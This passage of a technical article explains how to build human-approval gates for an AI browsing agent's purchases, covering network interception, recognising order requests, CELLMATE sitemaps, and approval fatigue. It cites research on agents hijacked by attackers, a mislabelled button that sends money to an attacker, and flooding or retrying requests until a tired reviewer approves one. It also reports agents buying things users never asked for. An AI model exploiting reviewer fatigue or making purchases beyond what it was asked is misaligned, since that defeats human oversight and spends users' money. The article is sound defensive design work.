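To read the requests, the proxy has to accept the browser's encrypted connection in the shop's place and open a second one to the shop. It gives the browser a certificate in the shop's name that it has signed itself. The browser rejects this certificate unless someone with control of the computer has set it to trust certificates signed by the proxy. Once the browser accepts the certificate, the proxy can read the whole request and the shop's replies. In the WooCommerce example, those replies include the basket's total, so the proxy can learn the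 price without access to the page. It can also read passwords and card numbers, which makes it an attractive target for attackers.

NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* documents both kinds of inspection in OpenShell. If the operator labels a destination "rest", the proxy decrypts the traffic and checks the method and path of each request. If the destination has no protocol label, the proxy lets the connection through without reading the contents.

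### Why approving a host is not enough

NVIDIA's NemoClaw, an open-source package for running agents in an OpenShell sandbox, requires approval for each host that isn't on the sandbox's list. When the agent tries to reach one, OpenShell blocks the request and shows it to an operator in a terminal window. According to NVIDIA's *Approve or Deny Agent Network Requests*, the operator sees the host, the port and the program that made the request, plus the method and path if available. Pressing "a" approves the request and adds the destination to the running policy, where it stays until somebody destroys and recreates the sandbox.

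This is a sensible way to stop an agent from sending files to an unknown server, but it doesn't work as a purchase gate. If the agent opens the shop that sells the coffee maker for the first time, the operator may approve the host so that the agent can look at prices. The product page, the basket, the delivery options and the order request all use that host, so the $54.67 order then goes through without another approval request. If the operator refuses, the agent can't buy the coffee maker or even look at it.

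Even when a shop uses a separate payment host, blocking that host until a human approves doesn't reliably gate the purchase. A shop that charges a saved card may contact the payment company from its own server, so the agent's machine never connects to that company. Other shops load the payment company's script as soon as the checkout opens, so the operator would have to approve the host before there was an order to review.

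OpenShell can apply finer rules. Its "read-only" setting permits only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which normally retrieve information. The agent could browse the shop but not fill a WooCommerce basket, which requires a POST. The "read-write" setting allows POST, so it would also let the agent place the order. A better choice would be "read-write" with a rule that denies POST to the checkout address. OpenShell gives denials priority, so this rule would override the general permission.

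The operator would still need a way to approve an individual order. With OpenShell's policy advisor, the agent can propose a new rule after a refusal, and a developer can approve it for a single method and path (NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor*). But the approved rule would stay in force and allow the next order too. OneCLI, another gateway for agents' traffic, comes closer to a commit gate. Its documentation includes a rule that requires approval to send an email through Gmail, and its rules can also include conditions on the request's body.

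NVIDIA's descriptions differ on whether a request is held until it is approved. *Which Open-Source Stack Lets a Human Operator Approve Every Network Request* (2026) describes each connection as held until the operator responds, but the policy advisor returns an error and has the agent retry after approval. Anyone who adapts this software for purchases should test which happens, because a retry sends a new order request that may not match the one the operator saw.

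### Which interception point to use

| Interception point | What the gate can read | Can it wait for a person? | What it can miss | Who can install it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click command | The action and the captured page | Yes | Other routes to the same order | The agent's developer |
| Button in the page | The page, including the total | Yes | Orders sent without that button | Any user, with an extension |
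| Chrome declarativeNetRequest | Address, method and tab | No, it only blocks | A changed order while the rule is lifted | Any Chrome user |
| Chrome webRequest, blocking | Address, method and body | No, it cancels and allows a retry | WebSocket messages; any order if its code crashes | An administrator |
| Chrome debugger and Fetch domain | Address, method and body | Yes | Frames and workers it hasn't attached to | Any Chrome user, after strong warnings |
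| Firefox blocking webRequest | Address, method and headers | Yes | Sites the user hasn't given it access to | Any Firefox user |
| Playwright route | Address, method and body | Yes | Redirected requests; requests another handler sends first | The agent's developer |
| Modified browser | The page and the request | Yes | Orders in formats it can't interpret | The browser's maker |
| Proxy without a trusted certificate | Usually host and port | Only before it allows the connection | The difference between browsing and buying | Whoever controls the computer or network |
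| Proxy with a trusted certificate | The request and the shop's replies | Yes, until the connection times out | Details that exist only in the page | Whoever can also install certificates |

A developer building an agent should hold the order request with a Playwright route on the browser context and read the total from the page before the final click. The program should also pause the agent's loop while the approver decides, or the agent may press the button again. If the developer finds in testing that a shop redirects order requests, they should use the Fetch domain directly.

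For a consumer, the best gate is one built into the agent's browser by its maker. Otherwise, an extension in Firefox can hold the order without debugger access. In Chrome, the consumer has to choose between an extension with debugger access, which can pause the order but requires a lot of trust, and one that blocks the order and has the agent try again. None of these helps if the agent uses a cloud browser, because the order request never passes through the consumer's computer. The consumer then has to rely on the agent's provider or the shop to ask for approval.

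A company should install an extension by policy on its managed machines and use webRequest to cancel any order that nobody has approved. Employees then don't have to install anything, and the company can use Chrome's policies to keep agents away from browser settings and developer tools. A proxy with a trusted company certificate is a useful second barrier because it can block requests to known order addresses from machines without the extension, while still letting people on those machines browse the shops.

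## Recognising the checkout button and the order request

To hold the order request, a gate has to distinguish it from the browser's other requests. The surest way is to buy something from the shop, record the requests the browser sends, and write a rule that matches the one that created the order.

### Recording a test checkout

A developer can do this by hand in four steps.

1. Open the browser's developer tools, set the network log to survive page changes, and buy something cheap. Otherwise the log may lose the order request when the confirmation page loads.
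2. Among the requests sent after the final click, find the one whose reply reports a new order. In the WooCommerce example this is the POST to "checkout", whose reply shows the order moving from draft to "on-hold".
3. Repeat the purchase with only that request blocked, and check that no order appears in the account's history.
4. Do the same for the shop's other routes to an order, such as "Buy now", guest checkout and express payment. Each may use a different request.

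Blocking a request can prevent an order even when a different request places it, so this test alone can't identify the order request. At some shops, the browser first sends the card details to a payment company, and blocking that request also prevents the order. A rule that matches only that request could miss purchases made with a saved card, because the browser may not send the card details again.

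The rule matches the order request by its method, address and, where necessary, body. Addresses often contain parts that change from one checkout to the next, so the rule needs wildcards there. If the developer copies the recorded address exactly, the rule may match only the order already placed. If the pattern is too broad, the rule may also hold requests that apply a coupon or check a postcode.

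When several operations share one address, as they can with GraphQL, the rule also has to specify the operation, which the gate must identify from the request body. If the gate can't read that body, it should treat the request as a possible order.

The rules fit into a short program:

```
for each request r from the agent's tab:
    if r matches an order rule:
        if the total is missing or out of date: refuse r
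        else: hold r and show the approver the total
    else if r matches a rule for a harmless request: send r
    else if r.method is GET, HEAD or OPTIONS: send r
    else: refuse r and log it for review
```

For the coffee maker, the order rule matches a POST to "checkout". The harmless list contains the three basket requests from the recording, which add the item, set the address and choose the delivery. The GET that opens the checkout passes because of its method. The program checks the order rules before the method, in case a shop breaks the HTTP convention by using GET to place orders.

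The last line of the program handles requests that may change something at the shop but match no rule. Refusing them can break a purchase, for example if the shop has introduced a new request for choosing delivery. Sending them would also let a new "Buy now" route through. The program could ask the approver, but a person shown an unfamiliar URL has little basis for a decision. A purchase gate should therefore refuse these requests by default, as long as somebody reads the log and adds the harmless ones to the list of allowed requests.

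### What a button's structure reveals

A gate can also check the button before the agent clicks it. The order request often lacks the price, so checking early gives the gate time to read the total while the checkout page is still open.

A label is an unreliable way to recognise a checkout button, because whoever writes the page can choose any label. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) built a test page where a button labelled "Save draft" submitted a transfer of 5,000 to an attacker's account. Hidden form fields held the amount and the recipient. A "Continue" button is also ambiguous, since it may lead from the address to the delivery options at one shop and place the order at another.

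A gate that looks for the words "Buy Now" can also raise a false alarm over an advertisement. Iqbal (2026), in *What It Is, Not What It Says*, describes a "Buy Now" button that an advertiser's script had added to a website's own page. The button sat inside an advertising link, so clicking it would follow the link.

Irshad and colleagues' browser inspects the HTML and ignores the button's label. When the agent is about to click, the browser finds the element and the form around it. It flags the click if the element is a submit control or a button in a POST form. It also flags typing that submits a POST form, and keyboard shortcuts such as Ctrl+Enter. It then reads the form's destination and the values of its fields, including hidden fields.

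This method found the transfer behind "Save draft", but it would not find the price of the coffee maker. The program takes the amount from form fields with names like "amount", "price", "total" or "qty", and WooCommerce's standard order fields don't include a total. If a form has a quantity field, the program could report a quantity of 1 as the amount.

In Irshad and colleagues' tests, the whole system blocked every attack and no legitimate tasks. But the suite had only 24 scenarios, all on small pages that the researchers had built, and a simple program took the place of the human approver. The lack of wrongful blocks is encouraging, but it is not an estimate of how often the check would interfere with legitimate purchases at real shops.

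HTML structure can also fail to show what an element does. Iqbal's system, INTACT, uses 76 rules to work out what each HTML element can do, and 14 more to adjust the result for the element's surroundings. For instance, text inside a link becomes clickable, and a disabled button does not respond. But the rules can't determine what a custom element does, because a script defines its behaviour. If a shop uses a custom element as its order button, INTACT will not click it unless the page declares it to be a button or something similar.

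Even for ordinary elements, the rules show only that a click can send a request. Iqbal leaves a separate layer to determine whether the request is a purchase. Many shops also build "Add to basket" as a submit button in a POST form, so a structural check would raise a warning at both the first and last steps of the coffee maker purchase.

### Letting the button warn and the request decide

In *WebOperator*, Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025) measured how often such warnings are right. Their agent explores websites and has to avoid actions it can't undo. Before a click, it treats most buttons as risky, except those with labels such as "back" or "search". After the click, it checks the requests the browser sent and treats a POST, PUT, DELETE or PATCH as confirmation that the action changed something.

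Only about 37% of the actions flagged in advance changed anything. A gate that prompted the user at every such warning would do so nearly three times for each real change, and many of those changes would be to the basket. The request check is a better basis for deciding when to interrupt the user. Dihan and colleagues run it only after the action, which is too late to prevent a purchase, so a commit gate has to run the same check while it holds the request.

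The two checks work well together if only the order request check decides whether to hold a purchase. When the agent is about to click a submit button on the checkout page, the gate reads and saves the total and the list of items. If an order request follows, the gate holds it and shows the approver the saved details. If none follows, the gate discards them without notifying the user. If an order request arrives without a detected click, perhaps because the agent pressed Enter or a script submitted the form, the gate still holds it and tries to obtain the total another way.

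A developer could instead have a language model judge each click. *WebGuard* (2025) includes a prompt for this, in which a model receives a screenshot with the target element highlighted and rates how serious the action's effects would be. The prompt lists adding an item to a cart as low risk and actions with legal or financial consequences as high risk. This can help at shops that nobody has written rules for. But a misleading page can fool this model too, so it should only add warnings, and a "low risk" answer should never release an order request.

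### CELLMATE's map of requests

Meng and colleagues designed CELLMATE around a file they call an agent sitemap, which lists a website's requests and gives each a name. At Amazon, a GET for the cart page is "ViewCart", a POST to the cart's address is "UpdateCart", and the POST that buys the contents is "PlaceOrder". Rules can then refer to "PlaceOrder" instead of an address. The researchers expect websites to host these files at a standard location, as they do with robots.txt.

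The PlaceOrder entry contains everything a purchase gate needs to recognise the order and find its price:

| Part of the entry | Value for Amazon |
|---|---|
| Method | POST |
| Address pattern | checkout/p/\*/spc/place-order\* |
| Body | No conditions |
| Value needed for a decision | totalAmount, a number |
| Where to read it | The fourth line of a list in the checkout page's order summary |

A separate set of policies specifies what the agent may do. Each policy allows an action, denies it, or allows it on a condition. The purchase policy, "purchase_amount_leq", applies to PlaceOrder. Its condition is a short JavaScript function that compares totalAmount with a limit called maxAmount.

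Suppose the user asks for a coffee maker from Amazon for at most $50. Before the agent starts, a language model identifies the website from the request, selects the smallest set of policies that allows the task, and sets `maxAmount` to 50. Its input is only the user's request and the available policies, so a product review can't influence its choices. A dialog then shows the user the policies and the limit, and the user can correct them.

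CELLMATE compiles the approved policies into a table that links each request to a decision. When the agent clicks the final button, the extension matches the POST request to PlaceOrder and runs the function with the saved total. Since the total of $54.67 is more than $50, the extension blocks the order.

A commit gate would ask the user for approval at this point. CELLMATE has the user approve the limit at the start and then applies it without asking again. It would block the coffee maker even if the user didn't mind paying another $4.67, and it would allow a $49 order for the wrong machine. To turn CELLMATE into a commit gate, a developer could keep the sitemap and replace the comparison with a request for approval, using an interception interface that can wait for the answer. CELLMATE can also count orders, which helps enforce limits on repeated purchases.

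### Reading $54.67 instead of $46.00

The checkout page for the coffee maker might show five amounts: $46.00 for the machine, a subtotal of $46.00, $4.99 for delivery, $3.68 for tax and a total of $54.67. A gate would read $46.00 if it took the first price on the page, or if it searched for the word "total" and stopped at "Subtotal". It would then treat the order as $4.00 under the limit when it is $4.67 over.

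CELLMATE avoids this by naming the exact element to read. The part of the extension that handles requests can't access the page, so a second script runs in the checkout page, watches that element and reports its value. CELLMATE saves the latest value until the order request arrives.

If a coupon or gift card adds a line to the list, the fourth line may no longer show the total. Meng and colleagues suggest that shops give the total an identifier, such as "cart-total", that stays the same when the layout changes. Until shops do so, the gate can at least add up the item, delivery and tax and check that they come to $54.67. If the sum is different, or if the value isn't a number in the expected currency, the gate should refuse the order.

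#### When the saved total is out of date

The total the gate reads can also be out of date by the time the order goes out. Suppose the agent first chooses free pickup, and the page shows $49.68. The agent then switches to delivery and immediately clicks the final button. If the page hasn't updated yet, the gate compares $49.68 with the limit and lets through an order that costs $54.67.

Meng and colleagues' remedy is to have the agent wait until one action has taken full effect before it takes the next. This depends partly on the shop. Amazon, for example, disables its checkout button after a quantity change until the new total appears. For other cases, the researchers put a small proxy between the agent and the browser to slow down rapid changes. The proxy makes the error less likely, but a slow shop could still take longer to update than the proxy waits.

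*Atomicity for Agents* (2026) proposes checking the page immediately before each action and pausing if relevant content has changed. A purchase gate can also mark its saved total as out of date whenever the browser sends a request that changes the basket, and block any order until it has read a new total. In the pickup example, the request that selects delivery would invalidate the saved total of $49.68.

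If the shop lets the browser retrieve the basket, the gate can get the total without reading the page. With WooCommerce, it can hold the order request, fetch the current basket from the shop and read the total from the reply. That total comes from the same stored basket that the shop will use for the order. WooCommerce gives amounts in the currency's smallest unit, so the gate has to convert 5467 to $54.67.

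#### Whether an attacker could fake the total

How easily an attacker can fake the total depends on how the gate reads it. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) present COBRA, which builds on CELLMATE but has a vision model read the screen. They acknowledge that COBRA can't reliably enforce a limit on the total if a checkout request carries only item numbers, because the model might mistake a price in an advertisement or customer review for the shop's own.

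A gate that reads one named element is much harder to fool with a review, because the review's text is elsewhere on the page. But a third-party script may be able to change the element itself. In September 2026, Iqbal loaded the landing pages of 1,270 popular websites and found that third-party scripts had modified the site's own elements on 65.8% of them. Most such changes are presumably harmless, and few of these pages were checkouts. Still, the finding is a good reason to get the total from the shop's server where possible.

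### How well CELLMATE worked

Meng and colleagues tested policy selection on 209 tasks adapted from an existing collection. Some tasks also required the model to fill in a value, such as a spending limit. To pass, the model had to choose the right policies and supply every value correctly.

| Test | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies for retail (149 tasks) | 96.6% | 97.3% | 99.3% |
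| Policies for travel (36 tasks) | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100% |
| Policies for version control (24 tasks) | 95.8% | 100% | 95.8% |
| Policies and values for retail (32 tasks) | 84.4% | 81.3% | 96.9% |
| Policies and values for travel (5 tasks) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Choosing policies was easier, and every result was above 94%. On retail tasks with values, the models made between one and six mistakes in 32 attempts. A common error was omitting a value that the request only implied. When asked to add a hair dryer to the basket and then change the quantity to three, models often left out the initial quantity of one. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better, but the results support showing the user the limit before the agent starts.

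Sometimes the model chose the wrong action. Asked to create a wishlist at the department store John Lewis and add a sofa costing less than $300, it selected a policy for adding items to the shopping cart, apparently because that policy had a price limit. If the model made a similar mistake with PlaceOrder, it could permit a purchase the user never requested. A gate that requires human approval for every order would still catch that purchase.

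To test CELLMATE's enforcement, the researchers assumed the worst case, in which an attacker fully controls the agent. They wrote 12 browser scripts that attempted attacks on GitLab, such as deleting a project or adding an attacker as a collaborator. The active policies allowed only what the user's task required, either commenting on an issue or upvoting it. CELLMATE blocked all 12 attacks.

The enforcement test involved no purchase, so it didn't test whether CELLMATE reads a shop's total correctly, keeps it up to date, or recognises every route to an order. All 12 attacks also required an action that the policies prohibited, and such attacks are the easiest for this kind of system to stop.

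Zingrillo and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence that rules for individual requests are worth the effort. They ran 19 attacks on GitLab and a Reddit-like forum, first with only a list of permitted hosts and then with CELLMATE's sitemaps as well. The list stopped the five attacks that contacted another website, but all 14 that misused the permitted site succeeded. When the sitemaps were added, all 19 attacks failed. Approving a shop's host would likewise not stop an attack that misuses the shop's own site.

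CELLMATE's extension added little delay. Without it, a series of 11 page visits on GitLab took 13.93 seconds on average. The extension added 7.25% with 100 entries in the sitemap, 10.10% with 200 and 15.0% with 300, or about two seconds at most. A purchase gate needs far fewer entries for a typical shop, and its user will spend more than two seconds reading the approval screen.

### Who should write the rules

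A gate's rules for each shop can come from the gate's developer or from the shop itself. A gate can also work without shop-specific rules by refusing every request that might change something. These options differ in how much upkeep they need and how often they stop a legitimate purchase, which is called a false block.

Rules written for each shop can be precise, because the developer has watched a real checkout. But someone has to record every shop's checkout, and record it again when it changes, because the old rule may stop matching. Meng and colleagues wrote entries for 51 GitLab operations by hand. A purchase gate might need only about a dozen entries per shop, but a user may ask the agent to buy from any of thousands of shops. Volunteers could share the work, as they do with EasyList, a public set of ad-blocking rules.

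Software can do part of the recording. Zingrillo and colleagues' MESA explores a website and has a language model draft the sitemap. The uncorrected drafts covered every operation needed for 18 of 25 tasks in one collection and 18 of 26 in another. With these drafts, COBRA completed 10 of 11 tasks that it had already completed with a list of hosts. MESA is useful for a first draft, but a person should still check that the sitemap includes the order request.

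Shops could save everyone this work by publishing the rules themselves, since they know their own order requests and can update the file whenever they change the checkout. But getting them to do it is difficult. Iqbal points out that websites have been slow to adopt established security measures, and Zingrillo and colleagues note that some sites depend on human visitors for advertising revenue. A shop also has less reason than its customer to worry about an order that is $4.67 over the limit.

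*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a file called agent-permissions.json, in which a website lists the buttons and links an agent may use and marks any that require human confirmation. A shop could mark its order button this way. The file is easier to write than a sitemap, but compliance is voluntary, as with robots.txt. Because the file describes elements on the page, a gate could use it to improve its early warnings but would still need a rule for the order request.

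A mistaken or malicious change to a published file could relabel the order request as something harmless. COBRA stores a fingerprint of each file the user approves, and if the file changes at all, COBRA does not use the new version until the user approves it. Few shoppers could judge such a change, so a gate's developer should review it for them and repeat the test checkout.

Refusing every unknown request that might change something requires almost no upkeep and catches any order sent by POST, even at a shop nobody has recorded, but it also blocks a great many harmless requests. In the coffee maker example, the gate would refuse the request that adds the machine to the basket, so the agent would never reach the checkout. If the gate prompted the user instead, the user would have to approve three harmless requests before seeing the order.

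| Source of the rules | Upkeep | False blocks | Orders it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate's developer, for each shop | High, and it grows with the number of shops | Few while the rules are current | New routes, if the gate sends unknown requests |
| The shop | Low for the gate's developer, moderate for the shop | Few if the file is complete | Orders missing from the file, if the gate sends unknown requests |
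| None; refuse unknown changes | Very low | Many, often at the first basket request | Orders sent by GET |

CELLMATE combines these approaches. It refuses requests to unrelated websites, but if a site's own sitemap is incomplete, it adds no protection beyond what the browser already offered, so an unlisted "Buy now" request could go through. That may be acceptable for a general tool that has to keep websites working, but a purchase gate should not copy it, because the gate is meant to stop exactly that request.

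A developer should record checkouts at the shops that the gate's users visit most and block unknown changes everywhere else. At an unrecorded shop, the agent can still compare coffee makers and report the best one, and the user can buy it by hand. If users keep returning to the same shop, its checkout is worth recording too.

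## Deciding which purchases need a person

A gate could ask the approver about every order request it recognises, but each question takes time and attention, and people who get too many may stop reading them. The table lists the main rules a gate can use to decide which purchases need approval.

| When the gate asks | What speaks for it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| For every order | No rule to get wrong | The approver may stop reading |
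| Above a spending limit | Few questions about cheap items | Wrong items under the limit; large purchases split into small ones |
| For a new shop or seller | Catches impostor shops | Unwanted items from familiar shops |
| When the request left a choice open | The user sees what the agent chose | Repeat orders that nobody needs |
| Unless a standing permission covers the order | The agent can buy while the user is away | Anything the permission describes too loosely |

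If an agent buys only a few things a month, it should ask the user about every order, because this takes a few minutes at most. Google does this with a test version of Gemini that can operate food and ride apps on phones, where users confirm the order (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps*).

A spending limit is the easiest rule to check in code, provided the gate compares it with the full total. A rule about new sellers should check the seller's name as well as the website, since a marketplace may host thousands of sellers. That rule would not stop the order with the descaling kit, which comes from the same shop as the coffee maker.

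A request for "a coffee maker for at most $50" lets the agent choose the machine, so the user should see its choice. A request for "another pack of the filters I bought in May" leaves the agent almost no choice. A gate can distinguish these cases without interpreting the request if it requires approval for every product the user has not personally picked.

### Buying when the price falls

In *Let AI do the hard parts of your holiday shopping*, Google promises that its "agentic checkout" will ask permission before it buys. The user chooses an item, including its size and colour, and sets a target price. When the price reaches the target, the user gets a notification that leads to a review page, and has to tap "Buy for me with GPay" there, according to Google's help pages. The preset price therefore determines when Google asks, and the user still decides whether to buy.

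The tracked price leaves out shipping and taxes, so a target of $50 would trigger a notification for the $46.00 coffee maker even though the order comes to $54.67. Google says that after the user confirms, the purchase goes through only if the final price is no higher than the confirmed total.

Waiting for a person's approval is a drawback when an item sells out in minutes. Someone who wants concert tickets that go on sale at 3 a.m. has to be awake to approve the purchase or give the agent permission in advance. In April 2026, Google's payment protocol for agents added "Human Not Present" payments, which let an agent buy things such as limited-release tickets within preset limits (The Next Web, *Google wants to own your entire shopping journey with Universal Cart*).

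### Standing permissions

A good standing permission contains only conditions that code can check. For example, a user could allow one pack of a particular coffee filter, from a named shop, for at most $15 including delivery, no more than once in 30 days. The user can then work out the worst case, which is 13 packs and $195 in a year. The user can't work out a worst case for "Keep the kitchen stocked, nothing over $50" because it doesn't limit the number of orders or what they contain.

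People seem reluctant to decide on purchases in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, including buying a $25 airport lounge pass and $12 of travel insurance. One group approved or refused each action. A second group answered only the questions that an automated reviewer passed on. A third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money.

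Of the 35 people who set rules, 31 chose "ask" for spending. They then approved more of the unrequested purchases than the people who had set no rules:

| Unrequested purchase | Approved, asked about every action | Approved, asked under their own rule |
|---|---|---|
| $12 travel insurance | 12 of 34 (35%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |
| $25 lounge pass | 11 of 34 (32%) | 19 of 31 (61%) |

The groups in the table are not quite comparable, because the second column omits four people whose rules kept them from being asked. If all four had been asked and refused, the approval rate would still be 54% (19 of 35). Over all seven unrequested actions, the block rate was about 20 percentage points lower in the group with rules than in the group that decided everything individually. The group with rules also averaged 10.9 questions instead of 18, so cutting the number of questions did not by itself make people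 more careful. Yan's experiment can't show why they approved more, and participants weren't risking their own money.

Broad categories may be part of the problem. A "never spend money" rule would have blocked the airport ride the user wanted, and an "allow" rule would have let the agent buy the lounge pass. Yan suggests that a system could notice repeated approvals and ask the user to confirm a narrower rule, such as one for a single recipient. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may come from fatigue. A gate could reasonably offer a permission for the coffee filters after the third order, but it should create one only if the user agrees to the exact terms.

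### When the case for a purchase is weak

A standing instruction such as "just buy the best match" leaves the agent to judge when it knows enough to buy. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) tested that judgement in 16 language models, using short descriptions of possible purchases based on real reviews of clothes and hotels. At first, everything in each description favoured buying. The researchers then changed one thing at a time, such as making the sale final or removing the information the shopper cared about. For example, a shopper who finds most shoes too narrow might see a sneaker in the right style with nothing about its width.

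Fifteen people judged 270 of these cases from the shopper's point of view, choosing between "don't buy", "confirm first" and "buy automatically". Even when everything favoured the purchase, 33 of 63 answers were "confirm first" and 4 were "don't buy". The annotators were role-playing and often disagreed, but the result is consistent with an Accenture survey the paper cites, in which only about one person in ten would let an agent complete a purchase alone.

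The models' caution depended heavily on the standing instruction. Shimizu and colleagues used five versions, from one that told the agent to buy only if certain to one that told it to just buy the best match. Under the strictest version, the models always declined to buy clothes without asking when the product information was missing or contradictory. Under the loosest, they declined in only 60% of such cases. For hotels, the figures were 98% and 59%. Some models, including GPT-5.5 and the Gemini models, stayed careful nearly throughout, while several smaller ones bought almost every time.

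A separate check corrected this. Before a purchase went through, a second, cheaper model read the product information and the shopper's main concern, and decided whether the information resolved the concern. If it did not, the system asked the user. The check caught every weakly supported purchase, at all five levels of instruction. The agent had rated the evidence as adequate in 40% of these purchases, so relying on its own assessment would have caught only 60%. It probably helped that the second model never saw the instruction to buy, so it had no task to finish.

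Under the loosest instruction, the check asked for 181 confirmations, compared with 657 if it had always asked. It asked needlessly about only 2% of well-supported purchases. The strictest instruction also prevented the weakly supported purchases, but with far more caution than the annotators wanted.

Real shops would be a harder test, because Shimizu and colleagues put the gaps into the product information themselves. The check agreed with their labels in 96% of cases, but they acknowledge that this agreement is partly built into the design, and they did not try the check on a live shop. The check looks only at product information. It could ask about a coffee maker of unknown height when the user needs one that fits under a shelf, but it would not detect that delivery takes the order over $50. Like a model that rates clicks, it should only add questions and never release an order.

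When the price was 20% above the shopper's stated limit, the models bought in only 0.4% of cases. But the description told them how the price compared with the limit, whereas a browser agent has to work out the full price itself. Models differed much more over sellers with no ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro never bought from one, while the least careful models did so in at least 93% of cases. A rule in code that requires a person's approval for every new seller would remove that difference.

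People also differ on which purchases need their approval. Shimizu and colleagues predicted a person's answers with a median accuracy of 79% after 30 to 40 examples, more than most shoppers would be willing to label. For the one annotator who judged every case, a rule learned from clothes was nearly useless for hotels. With each person's preferences in the prompt, every model made fewer purchases that the person would not have allowed, but the rates of such purchases still ranged from 11% to 48%. A user's rules therefore belong in the gate's settings, where code can apply them.

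### Two $49 orders and a $50 limit

A rule that compares each order with a fixed amount, like the one in CELLMATE's Amazon example, permits any number of orders below that amount. Suppose the limit is $50 and the agent orders a coffee maker for $49, fails to notice the confirmation page, and orders it again. Both orders pass, and the user pays $98. An attacker could also get around the limit by splitting a large purchase into small ones.

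*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem with an example in which a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is harmless, so only the earlier step reveals that the request breaks the user's rule. The order for a second coffee maker is similar, because it is wrong only if you know that the user already has one on the way.

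The gate needs two counters for each task or standing permission, one for the number of orders and one for the money spent. A request for "a coffee maker for at most $50" permits one order and $50 in total. If the agent orders a $49 coffee maker, the counters rise to 1 and $49. A second order for the same coffee maker would bring them to 2 and $98, so the gate holds it and tells the approver about the first order.

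Several details determine whether the counters work:

- **Orders at the same moment.** If the agent has two tabs open, both orders may reach the gate before either has gone through, and both checks would find $0 spent. The gate has to process one order at a time and add its total before releasing it. It can subtract the amount if the shop rejects the order, but if the outcome is unclear, the amount should stay counted.
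- **Several shops.** With a separate counter for each shop, an agent could spend $49 at each of ten shops, or $490. The counter should cover all of them.
- **The end of the month.** A limit of $200 per calendar month allows $200 on 31 March and another $200 on 1 April. A limit over any 30 days does not.
- **Subscriptions.** A $12 monthly subscription is a single order, but it costs $144 in a year. The gate should ask about any order that commits the user to later payments.

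Orders that the user approves by hand should also count toward a standing permission's spending limit. Otherwise the agent could still spend the full limit after the user has separately approved the same purchase. Card issuers can also set spending limits, but these cover the user's orders as well as the agent's unless the agent has its own card.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as the point where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The best measurements come from coding agents, which may ask permission for each command they run. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 107 software practitioners answered questions about permissions. Of these, 33.6% had become less careful over time, 20.6% approved requests by default, and only 47.7% believed they read requests carefully. Some people turn off permission requests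 altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and identifies automatic approval as a factor in 80 of them.

Anthropic also tested how often people catch a dangerous request, and reported the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). While 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, the researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

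Fatigue explains only part of that result, because even fresh testers missed five out of six dangerous commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic also published the figures to support making its automated reviewer the default. Still, the experiment was large, and the gap is too wide to dismiss.

Purchases are probably easier to judge than commands, because a shopper knows what they asked for and can understand a price. In Yan's study, about two thirds of the people asked about every action refused the insurance and the lounge pass. Anthropic's data suggest that people pay more attention to some questions than to others. Users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. People may treat a request to buy a $54.67 coffee maker more like a plan, at least if such requests are rare.

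A company whose employees approve orders all day could measure their attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to check whether the person notices. A purchase gate could occasionally show employees an obviously wrong order and block it even if they approved it.

#### Whether asking less is safer

In theory, a gate that sends fewer actions to a reviewer can be safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 requests perfectly and then becomes less reliable with each further one. When the reviewer had to check all of a coding agent's actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. Sending only the riskiest 64% of actions for review lowered that to 42%, because the reviewer was less tired. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one harmful action among harmless ones. With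 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40% of the time against a policy that sent most of them for review, and never against one that sent a quarter.

Turan states that these results follow from the assumed fatigue curve. No one had measured such a curve for people reviewing agents' actions. Anthropic's later figures support the assumed decline, but not the assumption that reviewers start out perfect. Those figures also come from sessions with dozens of requests, and few households would generate that many by shopping. The argument for asking selectively is much stronger for an office that places 200 orders a day.

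### Capping repeated requests

Even an alert approver makes mistakes, and an agent under an attacker's control can keep sending requests. If the approver misses each bad request independently with probability *m*, the chance of approving at least one of *n* bad requests is 1 − (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With a 10% chance of a miss, the chance over ten requests is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the gate limits the agent to three requests, the chance falls to 27%.

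| Chance of missing one bad request | 1 request | Cap of 3 | 10 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| 35%, as for the insurance in Yan's study | 35% | 73% | 99% |

The cap helps a good deal when the approver is careful, but much less when they are careless. Real requests are also not independent. Someone who has refused the descaling kit once may refuse it more quickly the second time, or approve it to stop the questions.

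Aljumaily and colleagues simulated the second possibility with an attacker who fully controls the agent. Their reviewer starts with a 90% chance of catching a bad request and becomes less reliable with each attempt and with the load of ordinary requests. When the reviewer was the only defence, the attacker got a severe action approved in every simulated episode. Even a reviewer who never tired failed in 92.6% of episodes, because the attacker could keep trying.

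The researchers then capped the number of requests in each episode, after which the system refused automatically:

| Cap on requests | Episodes with a severe action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
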